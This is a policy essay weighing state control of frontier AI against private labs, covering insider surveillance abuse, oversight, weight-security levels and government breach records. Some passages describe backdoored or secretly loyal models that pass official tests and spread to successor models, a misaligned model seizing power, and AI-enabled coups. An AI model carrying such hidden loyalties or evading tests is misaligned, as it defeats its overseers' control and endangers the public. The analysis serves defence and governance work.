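Under state control, AI models would probably do more sensitive work. A government that owned its best model would have fewer reasons to keep war plans or the names of spies from it, since no company would see the material. The government might also use AI agents to build the next model, which would give them write access to training data and code. A misaligned or backdoored agent could then pass its misalignment or backdoor on to that model.

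If a state lab's model misbehaved, fewer outsiders would be able to notice. METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave them transcripts, and Hugging Face was free to announce that it had been attacked. In a classified lab, outside testers would need clearances, and the victims of a runaway agent might be other secret offices. A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that testers' access matters a great deal. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A state lab could give cleared testers the same access, but there would be fewer of them, and all would answer to the government.

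A properly separated classified network would remove some of the dangers seen in 2026, because it has no path to the internet and all the reported break-ins depended on one. An agent there would find it much harder to reach outside computers or send secrets abroad. It could still damage anything else on the network, and people regularly bring in data from outside when they install updates or import collected material.

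A state could also control its suppliers more closely than most companies can. It could screen their staff, inspect their code, require records of where training data came from, and check the weights at every transfer. These measures would work better against altered weights and compromised software than against poisoned web pages, because even a national project would probably train on public text, and nobody can vet its millions of authors. The state's own staff would remain a danger, since an official with write access could plant a secret loyalty in a model as easily as a foreign spy could.

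If every agency used a single national model, one successful attack, such as a backdoor, could affect them all. Agencies that buy from several developers can give the same question to two models and investigate when the answers differ. This check is imperfect, because developers train on much of the same public text and one set of poisoned pages could reach every developer's model. It would be weaker still with a single national model, because a second copy would give the same corrupted answer as the first.

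## Officials who misuse their access

An official who commands a national AI project's system can do harm just by telling it what to do, whereas a spy inside the project has to steal something or let someone else in. Vetting is little help against such an official because the organisation has already decided to trust them, and defences against theft don't help because the official doesn't need to take anything.

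Such misuse can range from an employee looking up a girlfriend's phone calls, to an agency searching people's messages unlawfully or for political ends, to a small group using AI to seize power or to keep it after losing an election. The long record of snooping and unlawful searches gives some idea of how well the safeguards work. No one is known to have used AI to take over a state, so the concern about that is based on theory.

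### Staff who spied on people they knew

The NSA's internal watchdog described 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013). At least eight involved a spouse, a lover or a former lover. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone and had the agency monitor it, and the monitoring recorded his calls. A man posted abroad listened to foreign women's calls for about five years. On his first day of access, a member of the armed forces searched the system for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

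Audits exposed four of the 12 cases, including the search for the former girlfriend, which was found after four days. The agency learned of five others from lie-detector tests or the offenders' own reports, one of them seven years after the search. It learned about the man who had listened for five years because one of the women grew suspicious and told another government employee. Audits missed some of these cases for years, so there were probably others that nobody found. Even so, 12 proven cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff.

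The penalties were light. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before being punished, and the other two received reprimands. Two of the three military members lost rank and pay, and the third lost his access. The letter lists no prosecutions. AP's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) slightly overstates how many left before punishment, reporting that the workers were allowed to retire "in nearly every case".

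A state AI lab could expose more private information to officials who misuse their access. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, so a former partner's chat history might reveal far more than a list of phone calls. But the lab could also block more misuse. The NSA's system stopped one of the 12 offenders from searching for his home number because it belonged to an American. A model could check every search against the employee's assigned work before the search runs.

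### Unlawful searches by an agency

Searches that employees make for work can affect many more people. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some targets exchange messages with Americans, and those messages end up in the same database. The FBI may search the database for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

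The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, has repeatedly found that the FBI broke this rule. The Nation's *The FBI Is Back to Its Old Habits* cites a finding of 6,800 improper searches on one day in December 2017. An opinion of April 2022 put the total at about 278,000, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The searches covered people involved in the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd and people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In another case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence.

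Much of this looks more like carelessness than a political plot, since the searches affected people on both the left and the right. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) notes that no one opened the underlying messages after one set of improper searches. But an analyst who wanted to harm a campaign could have run the same search on its donors. American agencies have also spied for political reasons. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the NSA monitored the international communications of anti-war activists and two sitting senators.

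Later reforms had a large effect. The FBI tightened its procedures, and since 2024 the law has generally required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans in advance. These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025), then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). A government fact sheet, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, which would mean that about 80 of the 7,413 searches broke the rules.

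However, the rate covers only searches the FBI identified as searches of Americans' data. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes a secret court ruling of 17 March 2026 about filters that analysts used to narrow a broad search to one American's messages. Analysts reportedly did this without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law requires. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, points out that the audits and the annual count missed these searches. The court ordered the government to rebuild the filters but allowed collection to continue for another year.

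AI could create the same loophole on a much larger scale. An analyst might ask a model who has been criticising an American ambassador. The analyst enters no American's name, but the model may read thousands of Americans' messages to answer. Unless the rules count the model's reading as a search, even a complete log of searches would show nothing wrong.

### When fewer people have to agree

Mass surveillance used to need a huge workforce. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. Models can now do much of the reading, translating and cross-checking that such a workforce did. Replacing people with models leaves fewer who might refuse an order or report it.

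Officials have stopped abuses before by refusing to carry them out. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did not act on it. An AI agent with access to tax files might have started investigating at once, unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

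If an abusive plan needs k people, and each independently has a chance r of refusing or reporting it, the chance that everyone goes along is (1 − r)^k. When r is 5%, that chance is 0.6% for a plan that needs 100 people, 60% for one that needs ten, and 86% for one that needs three. A large workforce therefore makes abuse harder because any employee might refuse or report it, although it also makes espionage more likely because any employee might betray a legitimate secret.

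Real people are less independent than the formula assumes. Most Stasi staff did what they were told. American telegraph companies secretly gave copies of international telegrams to the NSA and its predecessors from 1945 to 1975, and nobody involved stopped it. Fear, habit and a belief that the work is lawful all make refusal less likely. Replacing people with AI would therefore probably matter most for plainly outrageous orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd, because people are most likely to refuse those.

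### Using AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. A leader who replaced those people with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their support.

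Exclusive access could help a group even before it had replaced anyone. Senior officials or the heads of an AI project might keep the best model for themselves and run many copies of it. The copies could design weapons, plan strategy, break into opponents' computers and write propaganda. Opponents with weaker models might be unable to respond in time.

A secret loyalty would let plotters use systems that other people believed they controlled. For example, the head of an AI project could have engineers train a model to serve him while still passing every official test. The armed forces might then install it in their weapons. Like a backdoor, the loyalty could also spread to any models this one helped build. A foreign service that plants a backdoor has to get past the developer's controls, but the person behind a secret loyalty may be in charge of those controls.

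There is no confirmed public case of a secret loyalty in a frontier model. The full scenario also depends on governments handing a great deal of military and administrative work to AI. Until they do, a plotter still has to persuade human soldiers to carry out the plan, however good it is. A less dramatic version would require much less delegation to AI. A government already in power could use AI to watch its opponents, search their records for offences and influence voters, without using the army.

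A plot of this kind could also fail in a way that is worse for everyone, if a misaligned model kept the power for itself. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it.

### What a single classified project could hide

Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best models fairly soon, which gives outsiders some idea of what those models can do. Forethought notes that a single project would not face this pressure. If its work were also classified, employees could go to prison for describing what its models can do. Officials might then use a model far ahead of any public one without Congress or the courts realising how large the gap was.

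Secrecy could also keep the public from learning that an agency had replaced its analysts with a model, or whose instructions the model followed. Need-to-know rules might keep employees from finding out too. One team could train the model, another connect it to military systems and a third write its instructions, without any of them knowing the whole plan.

Forethought's main concern about secret loyalties is that a single project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose them. Public models have millions of users and many critics. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed quickly, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. A carefully hidden loyalty would be much harder to spot, even with so many people looking.

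A government with a single project could design it to limit these dangers. Forethought suggests letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access, and restricting the project's right to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the government could reverse these policies. A competing lab is a stronger check because it has its own staff, its own models and its own reasons to expose a rival.

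### The danger from private executives

Supporters of state control can reply that a company's chief executive could do all of this with less public accountability. Voters cannot remove an executive, and no inspector general examines the company's files. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count the leaders of AI projects among the possible plotters.

Company employees have snooped too. In *An Ugly Truth* (2021), the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang report that Facebook dismissed 52 employees for misusing access to user data between January 2014 and August 2015. That is far more than the NSA's 12 cases in a decade, although the two organisations are too different to judge from these numbers which was safer. The NSA's watchdog described the NSA cases in an unclassified letter to a senator, while the public learned the Facebook figure from reporters.

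The reply is a good reason to regulate private labs but a weaker one to merge them with the state. An executive has no police, prosecutors or army. The government can investigate him, competitors can test his models, and his employees can resign and speak to the press. A state lab would put the model under the same leaders as the police, prosecutors and army, and those leaders could also classify evidence of what they had done. Elections might not solve this, because voters cannot punish an abuse they never hear about, and a group that used AI to keep power would be trying to escape elections.

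Keeping companies separate from the state doesn't guarantee safety either, since the telegraph companies cooperated with the government for 30 years. A state lab under strong outside supervision could be safer than a company whose founder answers to nobody. Much depends on whether outsiders can supervise secret work effectively.

### Checks that can work in secret

An inspector general can read classified files and question staff. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff investigating the CIA's interrogation programme. But inspectors need good records and job security. Congress's audit agency found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments, a type of early inquiry, and that the bureau thinks this probably undercounts the breaches (GAO, 2026). In January 2025 President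 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Courts can force an agency to change its methods. In its 2022 opinion, the surveillance court warned that it might limit how many FBI employees could use Section 702 data. However, the judges learn about most violations from the government. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes disputes between FBI and Justice Department lawyers that delayed reports of violations to the court. Independent advisers can also alert the judges to problems. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), one adviser told the court that vetting travellers with Section 702 data could reveal Americans' identities, which led to limits on the practice.

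The public often learns of a ruling late. The government released the April 2022 opinion 13 months after the court issued it. The law required the government to publish the March 2026 ruling, or at least a summary, by 13 September, but it had released neither by 27 October. Jay Clayton, who shares responsibility for the release as director of national intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force.

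Congressional committees can see much of what the public cannot, but secrecy limits what their members can do about it. In April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden warned colleagues that the court had found "major compliance problems", but he could not publish the ruling. Congress has more leverage when a surveillance law has an expiry date. Section 702 lapsed in June after Democrats refused to renew it while Bill Pulte was acting intelligence director. Existing court orders still let the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). If Congress created a national AI project without an expiry date, it would give up some of this leverage.

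Splitting authority means nobody can take a dangerous step alone. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* notes that compliance improved after the FBI's leaders allowed only lawyers to approve searches for Americans. The privacy board PCLOB also concluded that advance approval had helped, but the board's staff worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. An AI lab could require two people to approve any change to a model's training, removal of its refusals or copying of its weights. This would work best if the two people came from different institutions, because two officials with the same boss might both follow an unlawful order.

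Tamper-evident logs make it hard to rewrite the record afterwards. The system gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates it. If an official alters entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one will change. A court could keep a copy of the latest fingerprint each day and detect the alteration without having read the log. But this method protects only what the system records. It would not have exposed the FBI's filtered searches if the system never logged them as searches.

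Employees need a safe way to report abuse that the logs miss. In 2019 an intelligence officer used the legal channel to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The acting intelligence director held the complaint back, but the inspector general told Congress it existed, and the House later impeached Trump. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained internally about a surveillance programme and then spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour. AI researchers in a classified lab would also risk prosecution if they took their warnings to the press.

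### The price of letting more people check

Every inspector, judge or committee aide who examines a state lab is another person a foreign service could recruit. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying a secret in a given year, adding 50 overseers to 1,000 employees raises the chance of a betrayal from about 9.5% to 10%. That is a small increase in risk for much better supervision. But if only 50 people know a particular secret, adding 50 overseers doubles the risk, from 0.5% to 1%.

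Overseers can often do their work without their own copy of the material a thief would most want. An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty needs to test the model and examine its weights, but can do both on the lab's computers without being able to copy anything. Checking for unlawful surveillance is harder because the auditor has to read officials' searches, which may reveal whom the agency is watching. The agency could let a few cleared auditors choose a random sample of searches, so that nobody outside the agency needs the whole archive and officials cannot decide which searches the auditors see.

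Oversight can become meaningless when too few people are told about a programme. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A senator in the same position today would have even less chance of judging whether an AI model had a hidden loyalty.

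## What protection a state can add

A company can protect its lab by hiring good security staff, locking its doors and suing thieves. A government that controls the lab can also do things no company can, such as intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, search a suspect's home or send someone to prison.

### Powers that companies lack

| What a government has | Attack it helps to stop | What a company can do alone |
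|---|---|---|
| Secret warnings about foreign operations | A break-in or recruitment the lab hasn't noticed | Buy reports from security firms |
| Counterespionage investigators | A spy already on the staff | Monitor its own offices and computers |
| Specialist searches for listening devices | Hidden microphones and cameras | Hire private searchers |
| Official records for vetting | Recruits with false identities or hidden foreign ties | Check public records and references |
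| Sites with armed guards | Physical theft and sabotage | Hire guards with limited powers |
| Isolated networks with military encryption | Remote hacking | Build an isolated network with commercial equipment |
| Inspection of chips and buildings | Hardware that a supplier or builder has altered | Test samples and question suppliers |
| Criminal penalties for disclosure | Deliberate leaks | Dismiss the person, sue, or report a theft |

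Some of these resources depend on one another. In 1983 an ally told Washington that it had found a Soviet bug in its own communications equipment. The following year the NSA replaced about 11 tons of equipment at the American embassy in Moscow, shipped it home and X-rayed it. The agency eventually found 16 electric typewriters with hidden devices that transmitted what people typed. Earlier searches of the embassy had missed the devices, and a company would not have received the ally's tip that led to this one.

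A warning also has to reach someone who will believe it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian hackers in its network. The technician who took the call suspected a hoax, and the hackers stayed for months. Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to send regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and to speed up security clearances for the industry staff who would read them.

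*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) objects that American counterespionage is reactive and catches spies only after they have got in. That is often true, but investigators sometimes act earlier. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, began courting an engineer who worked on jet engines at GE Aviation. The FBI alerted the company, and the engineer agreed to help. He sent Xu documents that GE had made harmless and arranged to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

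Vetting staff and obtaining secure hardware are harder for a company to do alone. In their draft standard for reaching SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs. They concede that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether it could ever be enough for SL5. They also note that only the government and its contractors can get some of the best equipment, including encryption devices that the NSA has certified for secret traffic and chips from a programme of trusted factories.

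Government testers can use methods that commercial testers can't. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-day flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and then require quick repairs. Commercial testers have few zero-day flaws to spare and can't copy a foreign agency's secret techniques.

American secrecy law is strictest for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private scientist with no government contract. No similar law covers AI. Such a law could deter a researcher from describing a training method at a party, but it would also make ordinary conversations between researchers legally dangerous.

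Finally, a state can threaten to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. The participants rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important of the proposed measures, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Deterrence works only if the victim can tell who attacked, which is another reason to involve intelligence agencies.

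### What separates SL3 from SL4 and SL5

The leading American labs are reportedly at or just below SL3, so they have two difficult steps left to reach SL5. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a leading state service can mount more than 100 routine operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, while only a handful of operations get top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, supported by state access built up over decades.

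The table gives some of the main measures in the RAND study.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Central, restricted storage | Isolated storage | A completely isolated network, except for copies serving users |
| How staff use them | Software that makes copying difficult | Special hardware, with a physical limit on outgoing data | The same, with almost no outside connections |
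| People | Several people must approve sensitive actions | Occasional integrity tests, and no personal devices nearby | Supervised access for everyone |
| Hardware | Careful choice of suppliers | Audited code on every device | Components made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Even SL3 depends on knowing where every copy of the weights is. According to the talk *Security*, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would let a thief avoid the data centre.

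A state attacker is more likely than a criminal gang to get through each layer of security, so defending against one takes more layers. If the layers are independent and an attacker has a chance f of defeating each one, its chance of defeating all n is fⁿ. For illustration, a gang with a 30% chance against each layer would have a 9% chance against two. A state service with a 70% chance against each would have a 49% chance against two layers, 24% against four and 6% against eight. Real layers are rarely independent, since one corrupt administrator might be able to switch off several.

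### How an SL5 lab would work

Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no connection to the outside world, where the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run in an enclave. Researchers can't write and try out code there, as they normally would, but they can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network.

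Nobody may be alone in the rooms that hold this equipment, and at least two authorised people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Visitors, including repair staff, need a constant escort. The walls and equipment racks block radio signals, because computers give off faint emissions that a nearby spy might be able to interpret. Data sent by cable between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

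The most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works because weights are huge and most useful answers are short. If the weights take up S bytes, the limit is r bytes a second, and a thief can use a share f of that without anyone noticing, the theft takes

T = S / (f × r).

The table assumes weights of 2 terabytes and about 4 bytes for each token, the piece of a word a model produces at each step.

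| Limit on outgoing data | Text the model can send out | Time to steal the weights using the whole limit | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 250,000 tokens a second | 23 days | 231 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 25,000 tokens a second | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 2,500 tokens a second | 6.3 years | 63 years |

A lab with 1,000 AI agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need to send out 200 kilobytes a second. If the lab limited outgoing data to that rate, a thief who used all of it could take the weights in about 116 days. The lab could lower the limit by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out. Some experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective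 and very disruptive to legitimate work.

The limit would do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, because a training method might fit in a few kilobytes. An SL5 enclave could therefore keep a model safe without preventing a researcher from telling a friend how to build another.

Two technical problems remain unsolved. Nobody has a reliable way to find poisoned text in training data, so Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until staff and software had screened it. Current AI chips are also not secure enough. They increasingly support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's administrator and decrypts it only inside protected hardware. But commercial designers generally don't plan for an attacker who can physically open the machine. Chipmakers have to design protections against physical attack into the chip, which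 can take years.

### The cost in money and research speed

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies. The government would start with small pilot sites that could run finished models but not pre-train new ones. Until the pilots were ready, a lab that discovered a dangerous ability in a new model would have nowhere secure enough to keep that model.

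The loss of research speed is harder to estimate. Researchers would have to wait for others to review their code, leave their phones outside and have a colleague present for sensitive work. Splitting one training run between distant sites might also become impractical, because the data would exceed an enclave's outgoing limit and the draft standard would require couriers to carry it on encrypted drives. The draft standard mentions a once-a-day exchange as a speculative possibility.

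Commercial use also conflicts with SL5, because a company earns money by letting millions of people use its model over the internet, while SL5 is meant to cut the model off from outsiders. The draft standard avoids much of this conflict by concentrating on a lab that uses its best model mainly for AI research. A state could fund such a lab without customers, whereas a private company could do so only while its investors were willing to wait or its other products brought in enough money.

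Experts disagree about whether SL5 is the right target. Some whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The interviewees also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen.

### The case that labs cannot do this alone

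*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for state help. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the American government on AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab staff, former intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. In November 2024 they inspected a large data centre with some of the former soldiers.

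One of the soldiers described an attack that would cost less than $30,000 and put a $2 billion facility out of action. The facility's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The brothers say that none of the widely used security assessments they know of mentions this weakness, although the cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to prevent. They argue that government specialists should help design the buildings because companies can't defend against methods they have never heard of.

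Foreign-made parts are another concern. Many of the transformers, generators and cables in American data centres come from China. Servers contain a small chip that monitors temperature and power, keeps running when the machine is off, and has deep access to the system. One Taiwanese firm makes about 70% of these chips, so a spy who tampered with its products could reach many servers. Moving production to the United States would take years.

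A security expert told the brothers that SL4 would take 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". He thought SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres. Nevo adds two economic reasons why companies invest too little in security. They bear only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts a model, and a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind competitors.

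Readers have few ways to check the Gladstone report's strongest claims. Most of its interviewees are anonymous, and many details have been removed, including how the cheap attack would work. A former OpenAI researcher says in the report that managers left two serious flaws unfixed for months, but only his side is given. The report publishes no evidence for its judgement that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading labs. It dates from April 2025, and labs may have improved since then.

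The authors have interests too. They support much deeper government involvement and offer officials private briefings, and their company has previously worked for the State Department. Arnold suspects the company's relationship with the government explains its unusual access. Many of their interviewees have spent their careers planning or preventing attacks, so they might overestimate how likely an attack is, even if they are right that it would work.

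Gekker and colleagues also say that the labs face state threats that no single company can handle. This agreement is not fully independent, because Sella Nevo led the RAND study, wrote the proposal for an SL5 programme and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Some of his co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to labs and governments, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring the company business.

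Some of the Gladstone evidence also raises doubts about the government. A former cyber operative said the government could build an SL5 data centre, but knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. Several security officials said the process for top-secret clearances was too slow and ignored useful public information. In December 2024 the Energy Department told Gladstone that nobody could supply more than one gigawatt to a single site within a couple of years. People in the industry told Gladstone that three to five gigawatts was possible.

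### How well governments protect their own systems

The case for state protection assumes that governments are good at protecting their own secrets. The theft of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA, and of millions of government personnel files, is evidence against that assumption.

The SolarWinds attack also showed how poorly the government detected intruders. Its victims included the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The hackers also entered the networks of the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, although the Energy Department said they had reached only business systems. The first infected updates went out in the spring of 2020, but no federal agency recognised the operation before FireEye, a private security company, uncovered it that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

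In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The White House had counted nine victims by the end of the year. The hackers collected call records, especially from people around Washington, and listened to calls by some senior political figures. They also reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires them to make possible. This access might have shown the hackers which Chinese agents the FBI was watching. A state that required permanent official access to a lab's user logs would create a similar opening for hackers.

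Salt Typhoon also reached the military, spending about nine months inside one state's Army National Guard network, according to a Homeland Security memo that became public in 2025.

These break-ins mostly affected unclassified systems, and a state lab would presumably keep its weights on much better protected ones. But even isolated networks can be breached. In 2008 a malicious program got into classified American military networks, apparently on an infected flash drive, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. Guards can fail as well. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and painted slogans on the building that holds the plant's weapons-grade uranium before a guard stopped them.

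### The Mythos tests

The NSA's use of Mythos in 2026 gave the public a rare glimpse of how secure American classified systems are. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Warner claimed that the model had broken into almost all of them. On 23 June an unnamed official made a weaker claim to reporters, that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

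The best-supported claim is therefore that Mythos found weaknesses in some classified systems. Warner's stronger claim is second-hand and disputed. Nobody has said publicly which systems had weaknesses or how serious the weaknesses were. If the testers first gave the model an account inside the network, the result is better evidence of what an insider could do than of whether a foreign hacker could get in.

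The tests can also count in the government's favour. Mythos did not create the flaws it found, and a foreign service with a capable model might have found them first. More than 100 security experts and executives told the administration that Mythos was good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press. If they are right, a rival could find the same flaws without stealing Mythos. Early access would then have improved American security if technicians repaired the flaws before a rival could use them.

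There is no public evidence that they did. The 30-day head start in the June order may be too short to repair a system where staff have to test each update and carry it in by hand. If repairs took six months and a rival got a comparable model after four, the systems would be exposed to that rival for two months. Someone who stole the list of known weaknesses could use it at any point in the six months, so the government would have to guard the list at least as carefully as the systems.

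Nobody has published results from a similar test on a private lab's most protected systems. The same model might find just as many flaws there, so the flaws it found in government networks do not show that labs are safer.

### Secrets that lasted

Governments have kept some secrets for decades. The table describes three well-known cases.

| Secret | Who knew, and how they worked | How long it lasted |
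|---|---|---|
| Britain's reading of German codes in the Second World War | About 9,000 staff at the peak, most of whom knew only their own task | Germany did not discover it during the war, and most of the public learned of it in 1974 |
| The design principle of the hydrogen bomb | Cleared scientists at a few laboratories | An American magazine published it in 1979, 28 years after its discovery |
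| The F-117 stealth aircraft | Crews at a remote base in Nevada who for years flew only at night | The government acknowledged it in 1988, seven years after the first flight |

None of these secrets was kept perfectly. John Cairncross, who worked with the British codebreakers, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists tested a similar hydrogen bomb by 1955, and Britain and China had built their own before the magazine article appeared. Secrecy kept the design from the public for much longer than from determined states. People know about these cases only because the secrets eventually came out, so better-kept secrets may exist.

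All three programmes had little contact with outsiders, and two of them were fairly small. The codebreaking operation was large, but its managers divided the work so that few people understood all of it. The hydrogen bomb design also changed slowly enough that the same scientists and laboratories could look after it for years.

A frontier AI programme could meet the first condition for model weights by limiting control of them to a few dozen people and having everyone else use the model through a restricted system. Training methods are harder to confine to a small group because the researchers who improve a model need to understand them. Harris and Harris report that, according to lab researchers, some ideas that would let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently take an expert only ten minutes to explain. Managers could divide the work more strictly, but that might prevent the exchanges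 that lead to new ideas.

To keep outside contact low, the programme would have to give up many of the things AI labs do now, including serving the public and sending researchers to open conferences. Even then, it would need text from the internet and chips from foreign factories. Researchers elsewhere would also keep publishing. The Gladstone report notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek openly published three simple techniques that had made its models much cheaper to train.

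AI does not meet the condition of slow change, but its fast progress means a lab might not need to keep a model secret for long, since the best model in the world today may be ordinary in a year. If a secret has a 30% chance of leaking each year, it has an 84% chance of surviving six months and almost no chance of lasting 28 years. Fast progress helps less in protecting methods that remain useful in later models, or weights that could still help a terrorist after better models exist.

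Extreme secrecy can also cause a state to lose its own knowledge. American laboratories once made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When officials needed more of it in the 2000s, the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The agency spent years and tens of millions of dollars working out how to make the material again. A secret AI project with few written records could have a similar problem when its leading researchers leave.

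### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories already combine state secrecy with private AI. The federal government allocated $150 million through 2026 for them to develop AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a paper by a research intern at the think tank CSIS. The paper describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for national security research. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories are developing AI to detect threats and support decisions about the control of nuclear weapons.

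The laboratories have much of what Nevo wants for an SL5 site, including guards, cleared staff and isolated networks for nuclear weapons work. They also have a programme that gives some foreign citizens limited access to classified information. Harris and Harris propose expanding it so that a national AI project could employ more of the world's best researchers.

US nuclear weapons laboratories have a mixed security record. Los Alamos had been guarding nuclear secrets for more than half a century when two hard drives with nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault there in 2000. Searchers later found them behind a photocopier. In 2006, police on a drugs call found classified Los Alamos documents in a trailer, where a contractor's employee had taken them.

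The laboratories also do a lot of open science. CSIS warns that AI training, data storage and cloud tools often run on the laboratories' less restricted networks. An intruder looking for a company's AI secrets there might also learn something about nuclear weapons. A planned "American Science Cloud" would let universities and companies use the laboratories' data, and a spy could then attack the partner with the weakest security instead of Los Alamos.

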